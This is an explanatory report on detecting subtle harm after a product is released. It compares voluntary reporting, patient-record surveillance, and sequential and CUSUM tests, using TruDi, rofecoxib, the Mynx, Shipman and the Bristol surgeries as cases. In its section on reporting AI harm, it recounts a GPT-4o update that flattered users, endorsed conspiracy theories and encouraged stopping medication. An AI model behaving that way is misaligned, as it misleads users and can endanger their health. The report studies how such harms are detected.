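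Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), a roughly ninefold increase. Whether operations became more dangerous depends first on how many there were, which Reuters does not give. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, reports per operation did not change. If they used it twice as often, reports per operation rose more than fourfold. Use of a new device can easily grow ninefold in its first years, but only sales or hospital records could show whether use of TruDi did.

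Surgeons and manufacturers may also have become more likely to report problems. Surgeons who hear of a stroke during a sinus operation may start reporting problems they once put down to bad luck, and a lawsuit can alert a manufacturer to an event that it then has to report. Investigators could check for this by plotting monthly reports against the dates of the lawsuits and the first press coverage. They could also count the reports on competing navigation systems without AI over the same years. If those reports rose just as fast, AI would be an unlikely explanation for the increase.

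Finally, someone has to establish whether the AI could have caused the errors. Acclarent said it used machine learning to identify parts of a patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest path between two points. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the position of the instruments, and that information might come from another part of the system. The software logs of the operations, if they exist, would be better evidence on this than further reports.

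Had the software only made ordinary complications slightly more common, there might have been no jump in reports to investigate.

### Asking the public to report on AI

Most AI systems are not medical devices, and the public has no established place to report harm from them. The policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), urges governments to create one. It argues that the most serious risks often appear only after release, and that companies hold most of the information about them. It also argues that a reporting system could start small and grow, and might not need a new agency or a large budget.

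*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific design. People who have dealt with a particular AI system describe what went wrong, and an organisation collects these reports over time and looks for patterns. The organisation decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead it to act. This organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity that gathers reports from rejected loan applicants.

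Existing AI schemes lack at least one of these features. Public databases of AI incidents mostly gather news stories about many different systems, so they reveal little about how any one system behaves. Programmes that pay people to find faults tend to fix each fault separately. The US system for reporting suspected harm from vaccines has all the features that Dai and colleagues want. It covers particular products, and a rise in reports above the usual level leads to further investigation. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination.

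Their main example from AI is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release, but noticed it once enough users had made the same complaint, and had withdrawn the update by 29 April. This happened within about a week, without any formal system for collecting complaints.

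Dai and colleagues do not take this as proof that informal complaints are enough. The fault affected all kinds of users, and the replies were funny or alarming enough to share. A fault that affects a small group or produces dull replies might never spread on social media.

A formal reporting system could help detect some of these less obvious faults. Dai and colleagues describe software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients and tends to make mistakes when a medicine has to be taken on a schedule. A doctor who corrects one such mistake may think it unimportant. If 40 doctors report the same mistake, the hospital can see the pattern, warn its staff and tell the developer. Each doctor can already recognise the error, so the system only has to collect their reports.

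Reports would help much less if nobody could recognise the error. A patient whom an AI adviser sends home too early does not know what a doctor would have recommended without the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 105 bad outcomes instead of 100, suppose that one in ten people with a bad outcome reports it, whether or not they suspect the AI. There would be 10.5 reports per 1,000 cases with the AI and 10 without it. Detecting that difference would take about 636,000 cases in each group by the sample size formula, eleven times as many as with complete records. A slight difference in reporting could also produce the same gap without any harm, for example if 10.5% of people with bad outcomes reported them with the AI and 10% without it.

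AI developers have one advantage over drug regulators. A company that runs its own chatbot can count every conversation, so it can calculate complaints per million conversations and compare one version with the next. This would avoid the problem with the TruDi reports, which are hard to interpret because user numbers are missing. The complaint rate would still leave out harms that users didn't notice, and outsiders couldn't check it unless the company published its figures.

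### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some reporting compulsory for providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them. High-risk systems include certain AI used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, essential services and the courts. They also include AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

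Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to set up and document a system for monitoring their products after release. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its AI system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the AI system in a way that could affect the inquiry into the causes.

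For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, so deaths and injuries fall under the separate EU rules on devices.

Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they have little or no practical effect yet. In amendments that took effect in July 2026, the European Union postponed the part of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until the definition applies, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has to carry out the duties that depend on it. The European Commission explained this when it proposed the delay, in a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

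This probably explains why published dates differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties for many Annex I products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

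One aim of Article 73 is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The article is unlikely to achieve this for subtle harm, because the duty to report begins only when someone connects a particular event with the AI. In the earlier example, reviewers who judged the 105 bad outcomes one by one would clear the AI every time, so an honest provider could find no reasonable likelihood that the AI had caused any of them and report nothing. Even a provider that discovered the five extra bad outcomes might doubt whether it had anything to report, because the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to harm. That definition fits a single event better than five unidentifiable cases among 105.

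Article 72 has more potential, because it requires monitoring even if no one has noticed an incident. Its value for detecting subtle harm will depend on what providers choose to measure, since it does not require them to compare people's outcomes with those of a comparison group. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan, and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A provider could therefore track its system's accuracy and the complaints it receives without finding out whether more of the people affected had died, lost in court or defaulted.

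## How were hidden drug and device harms found in patient records?

Hospital records and insurance claims can provide the comparison group that spontaneous reports lack. Active surveillance means analysing such records regularly, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. Within a year, it linked the Mynx, a device for closing arteries, to extra complications. Randomised trials, rather than patient records, exposed the danger to the heart from a better-known product, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). Researchers have since checked whether old records would have shown that danger sooner.

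### How trials exposed rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. There was already some reason to worry that the drug could harm the heart. A heart attack usually starts with a blood clot, as Psaty (2004) explained to the US Senate. Aspirin makes clots less likely by stopping blood cells called platelets from clumping, but rofecoxib does not have this effect. Scientists at Merck, the manufacturer, had discussed the possible consequences in 1996.

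The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the results that reached the FDA in June 2000 showed heart attacks in 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Each group had about 4,000 people, so roughly 20 people had heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

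A trial that compares two drugs cannot show which one caused a difference. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. But to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Later evidence gave no sign of protection. *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies* put naproxen's relative risk of heart attack at 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.20).

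Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale. A placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe later settled whether it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. According to Karha and Topol, the trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, and its 2,600 participants had no history of heart disease. Each year, about 0.8% of those on the placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 1.5% of those on rofecoxib. The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11), and the gap appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it, according to Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004). The medical news site HCPLive reports that 21 of Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials of the drug had ended by December 2000, nearly four years before the withdrawal.

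Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible figure of 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. This is 80 million users multiplied by the APPROVe trial's excess of 16 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients. The calculation assumes that everyone took the drug for as long as the trial's participants, some of whom took it for three years. Many people took it only for short-term pain, so the true number is probably much lower. However, users who already had heart disease may have run a higher risk than the participants.

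### How doctors' choices distort the comparison

Some researchers had found the danger in patient records before Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Higher-dose rofecoxib linked to 3x greater risk of acute cardiac events* describes a study presented at a conference five weeks before the withdrawal. The risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was about three times as high for patients taking more than 25 mg a day as for patients on other painkillers. According to Topol, Merck responded to such studies by saying that only randomised trials could settle the matter.

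Merck had an interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. Confounding by indication arises when the reason for choosing a product also affects the outcome. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (Florentinus, Heerdink and colleagues, 2005) found that doctors had selectively prescribed rofecoxib to patients with more heart disease, who would have had more heart attacks on any painkiller.

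A harmless product can look dangerous if doctors give it mainly to frailer patients. Suppose 1,000 frail patients each have a 20% risk of a bad outcome and 1,000 healthier patients each have a 5% risk, and neither of two drugs changes those risks. Doctors give the new drug to 700 of the frail patients and 300 of the healthier ones, and the old drug to the rest. The 1,000 patients on the new drug would have 140 + 15 = 155 bad outcomes, and the 1,000 on the old drug would have 60 + 35 = 95. The new drug would appear to raise the risk by a factor of 155/95, or 1.63.

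Choosing the right comparison group removes part of this bias. Rofecoxib users differ in many ways from people who take no painkiller, including in their pain, so it is better to compare them with people who take another painkiller for the same complaint. Cook, Tiwari and colleagues (2011), in *Sequential Testing Working Group Report*, written for an FDA surveillance project, suggest comparing users of a new diabetes drug with users of another diabetes drug. They add that researchers would still need to adjust for the clinic, because prescribing habits vary, and perhaps for the patients' characteristics.

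For such a comparison to work, any remaining reasons for choosing one drug over the other must be unrelated to the outcome. Researchers also need to know how the comparison drug affects that outcome. The same pooled studies that found no added risk from naproxen found a relative risk of heart attack of 1.34 for rofecoxib, 1.14 for ibuprofen, 1.12 for celecoxib and 1.38 for diclofenac. Rofecoxib would therefore appear to carry an 18% higher risk than ibuprofen (1.34/1.14) but a slightly lower risk than diclofenac, so a researcher who compared it only with diclofenac would have found no added risk. In the same way, a hospital that compared two AI advisers with the same flaw would find nothing wrong with either.

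### Would patient records have shown the harm sooner?

Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, replayed old claims data from nine US health plans as if it were arriving for the first time. They tested five known drug harms and, as negative controls, two drug–event pairs with no known link. Four of the five harms produced signals, after 13 to 39 months, and neither control did. For comparison, rofecoxib was on sale for 64 months.

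This is encouraging, but two negative controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that raised false alarms for half of all harmless drugs would still have a one-in-four chance of raising none for these two. The timing of signals also depended on the rules for which patients and diagnoses to count. When Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2009) repeated the test with looser rules in *Early adverse drug event signal detection within population-based health networks*, the amount of data grew by only about 10 to 20%, but signals tended to come 10 to 16 months earlier. Researchers who already know that a drug is harmful can try several sets of rules and report the fastest, but a regulator watching a new drug has to choose the rules in advance.

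Two recent studies examined rofecoxib. Abbasi, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Epidemiological Analyses of Real-World Data*, used Danish national registers and found that their analysis would have detected the drug's harm 3.5 years before it was withdrawn. Moslemzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on records from British general practices. Each team used one design that compares different people and one self-controlled design, which compares each person with themselves at other times.

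| Study and design | First signal, years after launch | Final estimate of relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, self-controlled | 1.5 | 1.12 (0.99 to 1.27) |
| Denmark, rofecoxib users against ibuprofen users | 3.5 | 1.31 |
| Britain, self-controlled | 2 | 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18) |
| Britain, current users against past users | 3 | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29) |

The British self-controlled analysis covered about 3,200 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. It compared their use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in up to four earlier three-month periods. If the drug were harmless and its use steady, patients should have been taking it about equally often just before the event and earlier. Instead, they were taking it in 42% of the periods just before the event and 29% of the earlier ones. The odds (the share taking the drug divided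 by the share not taking it) were therefore 0.72 and 0.41. Their ratio is 1.76, or 1.83 after adjustment for age. When events are uncommon, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk.

A patient's stable characteristics cannot distort such a comparison, because someone who smokes or has a weak heart in one period usually does in the other too. But the design works only if the harm begins soon after people start taking the drug and fades soon after they stop. Rofecoxib fits this poorly, since the excess took 18 months to appear in APPROVe, and the British records showed no clear increase among people who had taken the drug for less than three months. The design also requires that nothing else affecting the risk changes at the same time. If early heart trouble felt like shoulder pain, for example, some people would get a painkiller shortly before a heart attack that was already developing.

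Use of the drug must also be steady over time, because rising use inflates the self-controlled estimate, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn of their own. They required the earlier periods to fall after the drug's launch but did not require them to fall after the patient's first prescription, so some patients could not yet have been taking the drug during them. The estimate was 3.94 at two years, when the drug was still new, and had fallen to 1.83 by the end. This suggests that much of the early signal came from growing sales.

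The Danish team used a version of the design that corrects for such trends by making the same comparison over time among people who had no heart attack. The correction can be large. In the British data, 37.5% of the patients without a heart attack were taking rofecoxib at the date of comparison. If 29% of them had been taking it earlier, their odds ratio would be 1.46 from the rise in use alone. Dividing by 1.46 would lower the 1.76 to about 1.2. The correction is valid only if use would have risen equally fast in both groups.

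Even with this correction, the Danish evidence for early detection is weak. The self-controlled design produced a signal at an odds ratio of 1.42, but the estimate later shrank to 1.12, with an interval that includes 1 (no effect). The researchers chose the signal threshold ad hoc and did not correct for repeated looks, each of which raises the probability of a false signal. An estimate is also more likely to cross the threshold when chance has inflated it, so some shrinkage would be normal even for a real harm.

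The Danish comparison between people took two years longer to give a signal, and its result depended on the comparison drug. The final estimate was 1.31 against ibuprofen and 1.05 (0.86 to 1.28) against celecoxib, a newer drug of the same type as rofecoxib. Celecoxib may also raise the risk of heart attack, so that comparing the two hides part of rofecoxib's harm. Or doctors may have given both newer drugs to sicker patients, so that the comparison with ibuprofen exaggerates the harm. The pooled studies imply a ratio of 1.20 between rofecoxib and celecoxib, which lies inside the Danish interval, so the Danish data fit a real harm about as well as no harm.

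The most believable early signal came from British records, in a comparison of current users with people who had stopped. At two years the relative risk was 1.48, but this was too uncertain to count as a signal (0.95 to 2.32). At three years it was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81), which remained statistically significant after correction for five yearly looks, though the estimate later fell to 1.18. On this evidence, British records could have confirmed the danger by mid-2002, more than two years before the withdrawal. A warning had already come from VIGOR in 2000, but the British records could have weakened Merck's argument about naproxen, because this comparison did not involve naproxen users.

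In a study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues, the link with heart attacks showed up in patient records from seven European health databases four years earlier than in the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports.

### The Mynx: a device harm found within a year

Doctors often open a blocked heart artery by threading a thin tube up from an artery in the groin, which leaves a hole they then have to close. The Mynx is one of several devices for closing this hole. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017), Resnic, Majithia and colleagues tested the Mynx because doctors already suspected that it caused extra complications. They analysed data from a national registry of heart procedures with software called DELTA, which repeated the analysis every quarter as new data arrived.

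The study covered 73,124 patients who received a Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013, and paired each with a similar patient who received another closure device. According to Medical Xpress' *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017), 1.21% of the Mynx patients had a complication such as bleeding at the puncture site, compared with 0.76% of the others. The relative risk was 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78). The excess of 4.5 per 1,000 patients is close to the five per 1,000 in the AI adviser example.

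The Mynx group had about 885 complications, roughly 330 more than expected. The excess was 37% of the total, so a review of single cases would have cleared the Mynx. The registry gave its first alert after three quarters. A single test needs about 7,500 patients per group to detect a difference of this size, according to the sample size formula, and the registry gained about 6,600 Mynx patients each quarter. The software also set a stricter standard for early analyses to allow for repeated testing, which probably explains part of the wait.

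Majithia, Matheny and colleagues explain in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification* how DELTA found similar patients. The software estimated each patient's probability of receiving a Mynx, called the propensity score, from 15 recorded characteristics, including age, diabetes and kidney function. It then paired each Mynx patient with someone who received a different device, whose procedure took place within six months of theirs, and whose score differed by no more than one percentage point.

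Propensity matching would solve the problem of the frail patients described above. Frail patients have a 70% chance of receiving the new drug and healthier patients a 30% chance. Matching on these scores gives 300 pairs of frail patients and 300 pairs of healthier ones. Each drug then has 60 + 15 = 75 bad outcomes among 600 patients, so the relative risk is correctly 1. The comparison leaves out the other 800 of the 2,000 patients, who have no match. Matching fails if doctors give one product to nearly everyone of a certain kind, because few similar patients receive the other. This was not a problem with the Mynx, where every patient had a match.

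Matching's main weakness is that it balances only what the records contain. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) quotes an editorial suggesting that doctors may have chosen the Mynx for arteries that looked harder to close. The editorial also noted that doctors need practice with such devices, so some of the complications may have come from inexperience. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that the registry did not record where on the artery doctors made the puncture.

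As a rough calculation, suppose a difficult artery triples the risk of complications, and 10% of the comparison patients had one. If the Mynx added no risk, 45% of its patients would need to have had difficult arteries to produce a relative risk of 1.59. That is possible, but the two groups would have to be very different. A relative risk of 1.05 would require only 13%. Differences that small are easy to miss, so matching protects much less against them when the suspected harm is small.

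Resnic and colleagues confirmed all the alerts in 48,992 later patients. This makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out a hidden difference, because doctors could have kept choosing the Mynx for the same kinds of artery. *Femoral Artery Closure Devices vs Manual Compression During Cardiac Catheterization* provides somewhat more independent support. It found more haematomas (collections of blood under the skin) with the Mynx than with two rival devices, although it did not assign the devices at random either.

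Detecting harm quickly matters because products change. Michael Matheny, who developed DELTA, told Medical Xpress that a manufacturer may begin altering a device within two or three years of launch and can then say that older findings no longer apply.

When Majithia and colleagues added data on the Mynx going back to July 2009, the alert came a year sooner, before another 24,949 patients had received the device. They estimate that a recall at that point could have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications, but this looks too high. They reported complication rates of 1.20% with the Mynx and 0.73% with other devices, a difference of only about 516 complications among all 109,857 Mynx patients in the study. Their estimate probably includes complications that patients would also have had with other devices.

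No recall followed in any case. The Mynx was still on sale in 2017, though Matheny expected doctors to use it less.

### Checking the method with negative controls

Negative controls can also be outcomes that the product should not affect, like the hernias in the French study of methylphenidate and the bruised toes in the flu-vaccine test. A good control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest, a condition that is easy to overlook.

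In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) counted admissions for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals. The rate was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on the market than before its launch and after its withdrawal. The researchers also counted admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and aortic aneurysm to check that the hospitals had not begun to attract different patients. None of these admissions rose and fell with those for heart attacks.

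Rofecoxib cannot explain an increase of that size. US pharmacies filled about 25 million prescriptions for it in 2001. If each lasted a month, about two million people were taking it at a time, less than 1% of the population. Even if 5% of the people at risk of a heart attack took it and it doubled their risk, the total number of heart attacks would rise by only 5%. Something else must have increased the number of recorded heart attacks, perhaps the more sensitive blood tests that came into use around 2000. Better tests for heart attacks would not affect the number of appendicitis cases, so these negative controls could not have revealed such a change.

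With a few dozen negative controls, researchers can also correct the result, which is called calibration. They estimate the relative risk for every control, where the true value should be 1, and measure how far the estimates are from 1 on average and how much they vary beyond what chance would produce. They then divide the relative risk for the outcome of interest by the average bias, and widen its confidence interval to allow for the variation:

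calibrated standard error = √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk, and τ is the variation in bias from one control to another on the same scale. Suppose negative controls for the Mynx had shown an average relative risk of 1.10, with τ = 0.10, or about 10%. The estimate would fall from 1.59 to 1.45, and the interval would widen from 1.42–1.78 to 1.15–1.81, but the harm would still be clear because the whole interval would be above 1.

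An AI adviser that raised bad outcomes from 10% to 10.5%, a risk ratio of 1.05, would be harder to detect. With 57,700 cases in each group, the interval around that ratio would run from about 1.01 to 1.09. If τ, the spread of the bias, were 0.10, the interval would widen to 0.86–1.28, even if the average bias were zero. However many cases the records contained, the interval could exclude 1 only if τ were below about 0.025.

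## How can outcomes be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

A hospital that adopts an AI adviser will probably check the results every month or every quarter rather than wait for 57,700 cases. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the AI is harmless and the hospital tests all the data collected so far at the 5% level after each new batch of cases. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred (about two years of weekly checks).

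In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson offered doctors a simple remedy, which Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Researchers who plan ten looks at their data can require a p-value below 1.07% at each look, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The threshold depends on the number of looks, so they have to fix that number in advance. This suits a clinical trial with an end date, but not an AI system that a hospital may keep using indefinitely.

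### A running score

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, does not require the number of looks at the data to be fixed in advance. It compares how likely the observed outcomes are under two hypotheses. Suppose every patient has a 10% risk of dying, and the hospital wants to know whether an AI adviser has doubled the odds of death from 1:9 to 2:9, which would raise the risk to 2/11, or 18.2%. A death is 18.2/10 = 1.82 times as likely if the odds have doubled, and a survival is 81.8/90 = 0.91 times as likely. The test multiplies these factors together across patients. Adding their logarithms is easier, so each death adds 0.598 to a running sum and each survival subtracts 0.095.

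The test ends when the sum reaches one of two boundaries:

upper boundary (harm) = ln[(1 − β)/α]

lower boundary (no harm) = −ln[(1 − α)/β]

α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of missing a real harm. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. Starting from zero, the sum would cross the upper boundary after five deaths in a row, or the lower one after 24 survivals in a row.

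The hospital can tune the test to a smaller harm, such as a rise from 10% to 10.5%. Each death then adds 0.049 and each survival subtracts 0.0056. If the harm is real, the test takes about 17,400 cases on average to reach a boundary, while a single test with the same error rates would take about 31,400. Both are well below 57,700, mainly because these tests treat the 10% base rate as known and so need no comparison group. If the true base rate is slightly different, the result will be wrong.

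Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied the test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, using the DELTA software that later flagged the Mynx. Over 83 hospital-years, the state had named hospitals with unusually high death rates five times. The test flagged all five cases and raised one false alarm. It could also have warned hospitals much earlier, because the first official finding against a hospital became public at least two years after the state had collected the data. But the researchers used records that state staff had checked by hand, and live records would contain more errors.

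Matheny and colleagues set their test to detect doubled odds, and they note that it could miss an odds ratio of 1.1 or 1.2. With the scores above, the sum tends to rise only if more than 13.75% of patients die. If an AI adviser raised the death rate from 10% to 10.5%, the sum would tend to fall, and the test would most likely end at the lower boundary, clearing the AI.

Drug-safety researchers often don't know in advance how large a harm to look for, so many use a maximised version of the test. Brown and colleagues used it when they replayed old insurance claims for rofecoxib and other drugs. Instead of a fixed alternative such as doubled odds, it uses whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best. For counts of bad outcomes, the test statistic is:

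observed × ln(observed/expected) − (observed − expected)

The statistic is zero if the observed number is no higher than expected. If analysts expect 50 bad outcomes, the statistic is 0.9 when they see 60 and 5.4 when they see 75. The alarm threshold depends on how long they plan to monitor. It is about 4 if they plan to stop when the expected number of bad outcomes reaches 100, so 60 would not raise an alarm and 75 would. A low value does not end monitoring early, so monitoring continues until an alarm or the planned end.

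### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

A product can be safe for years and then become harmful, for example after a software update. A simple running sum would be slow to detect this because it falls while the product is safe. Over 1,000 patients with an unchanged 10% risk of death, the sum in the first example would fall to about −26. If the odds of death then doubled, the sum would take about 850 more patients to return to zero.

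The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, added an adjustment for each patient's risk. To detect doubled odds, the scores for a patient with predicted risk p are:

death: + ln[2/(1 + p)]

survival: − ln(1 + p)

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

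This makes unexpected deaths count for more than expected ones. For a patient with a 10% risk, a death adds 0.598 and a survival subtracts 0.095, as before. For a patient with a 2.5% risk, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 54% risk, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen limit. Unlike Wald's test, a CUSUM has no overall false-alarm rate, because if it runs long enough it will eventually raise a false alarm. Its designers look instead at the average number of patients before an alarm. If every patient has a 10% risk, the figures are roughly these:

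| Limit | Patients before a false alarm, if nothing has changed | Patients before an alarm, if the odds have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 4,300 | 120 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 170 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 6 makes false alarms about 25 times rarer, while detection takes only a little over twice as long. Steiner and colleagues chose a limit of 4.5 for a British heart surgery centre where about 6.5% of patients died. They calculated that false alarms would occur about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years, and that the chart would detect a doubling in the odds of death after an average of 215 patients.

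Without risk adjustment, the surgeons' charts gave two misleading signals. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and their chart signalled in 1995 that they were unusually good. One experienced surgeon set off an alarm for high mortality in late 1994. Both signals disappeared once Steiner and colleagues adjusted for risk, because trainees received easier cases than experienced surgeons did.

Many surgeons prefer a simpler chart that adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, note that surgeons can read it without statistical training. But it is slower. When Steiner and colleagues used such scores, with the same rate of false alarms, they needed 485 patients instead of 215 to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

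For subtle harm, the hospital must again tune the chart to a small increase. With a limit of 4.5, a chart designed to detect doubled odds would sound an alarm after about 2,700 patients on average if an AI raised deaths from 10% to 10.5%, and after about 4,300 if the AI were harmless, so an alarm would be weak evidence of harm. A chart designed for the smaller rise would take about 26,000 patients to detect it, but would sound a false alarm only about once every 600,000 patients.

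The predicted risks must then be extremely accurate, because predictions that were 5% too low would affect the chart in the same way as a harmful AI. Timing can cause a similar error. If the outcome is death within 30 days, a hospital learns of a death at once but can confirm a survival only on day 30. Scoring each result as soon as it is known would push the sum too high, so the hospital should score every patient on day 30.

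### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered his patients, usually by injecting them with diamorphine (heroin). The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) found that he had killed 215 people between 1975 and 1998. According to The National Archives, the inquiry's final report put the total at about 250.

Most of the victims were elderly, and many lived alone. Shipman said they had died of heart attacks, strokes or old age, and relatives usually believed him. Officials registered all but three of the 215 deaths based on his own certificates. Most of the bodies were cremated, which required a second doctor to confirm the cause of death and a third to check the paperwork, but neither check exposed him. Patients generally liked him, and many called him the best doctor in Hyde.

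Once investigators suspected Shipman, they could often recognise his killings individually. Healthy people had died within minutes of his visits, sitting fully dressed in their chairs, and his records contradicted what he had told their families. An AI adviser whose recommendations are all defensible would leave no such evidence. Shipman's case still matters because even murder went unnoticed for more than twenty years. Many of the deaths were sudden and shocked the families, but most of the victims were old enough that a fatal heart attack or stroke seemed plausible. A count of his patients' deaths could have given someone a reason to investigate.

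Counting deaths also gave a total close to the one the inquiry later reached. Richard Baker, a professor of health care quality, compared the deaths Shipman had certified with those certified by other local doctors and estimated 236 excess deaths. The inquiry's figure was about 250.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a sequential test could have raised the alarm. Their answer was either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on which doctors they compared Shipman with. The difference is enormous:

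| Alarm at the end of | Confirmed killings by then | Confirmed killings still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 31 | 184 |
| 1997 | 197 | 18 |

The table's yearly counts of killings come from the inquiry's findings and leave out 45 deaths that the inquiry found suspicious but could not settle. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) includes those deaths and counts 64 victims by the end of 1985.

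Even the later date depends on hindsight. Spiegelhalter and Best describe Shipman as only "theoretically detectable" in 1985, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients. Researchers who later tried to assemble such data could go back only to 1993. The analysts also knew which doctor to examine and that his victims were mostly elderly. Spiegelhalter and Best show Baker's figures for patients over 64 who died at home or at the practice, where Shipman did most of his killing. A health authority in 1985 would have had no reason to single out those deaths.

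Monitoring to catch Shipman would also have had to cover every other doctor. Researchers at Imperial College London tested such monitoring by applying CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors set off an alarm. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates among their patients. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 290 besides Shipman. Investigating that many doctors to find one mass murderer might be worthwhile, but only if the investigators first looked for innocent explanations, as Spiegelhalter and Best recommend.

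Counting deaths across a large group can also hide harm done in one part of it. Shipman killed 71 of his victims while working in a practice with several other doctors. If an authority had counted deaths by practice, his 11 killings in 1985 would have been mixed with the ordinary deaths of his colleagues' patients. A hospital that counts all its deaths together could miss harm from an AI system that only one department uses.

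### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the same test to babies under one year old who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. Some babies died after such operations at every hospital, so a death alone did not suggest poor care. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical centre. For that inquiry, *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) compared the hospital's results with those of other specialist centres.

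The test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had come out, in time to prevent some of those deaths. The test needs an expected death rate, which had to come from the register because Bristol's own records could show only how many babies had died there.

The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew which hospital, operations and age group to examine. As a partial check, they ran the test on a team of London surgeons who operated on adults and found no significant departure from expected results. The absence of an alarm for one team is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare across a whole country.

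### Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

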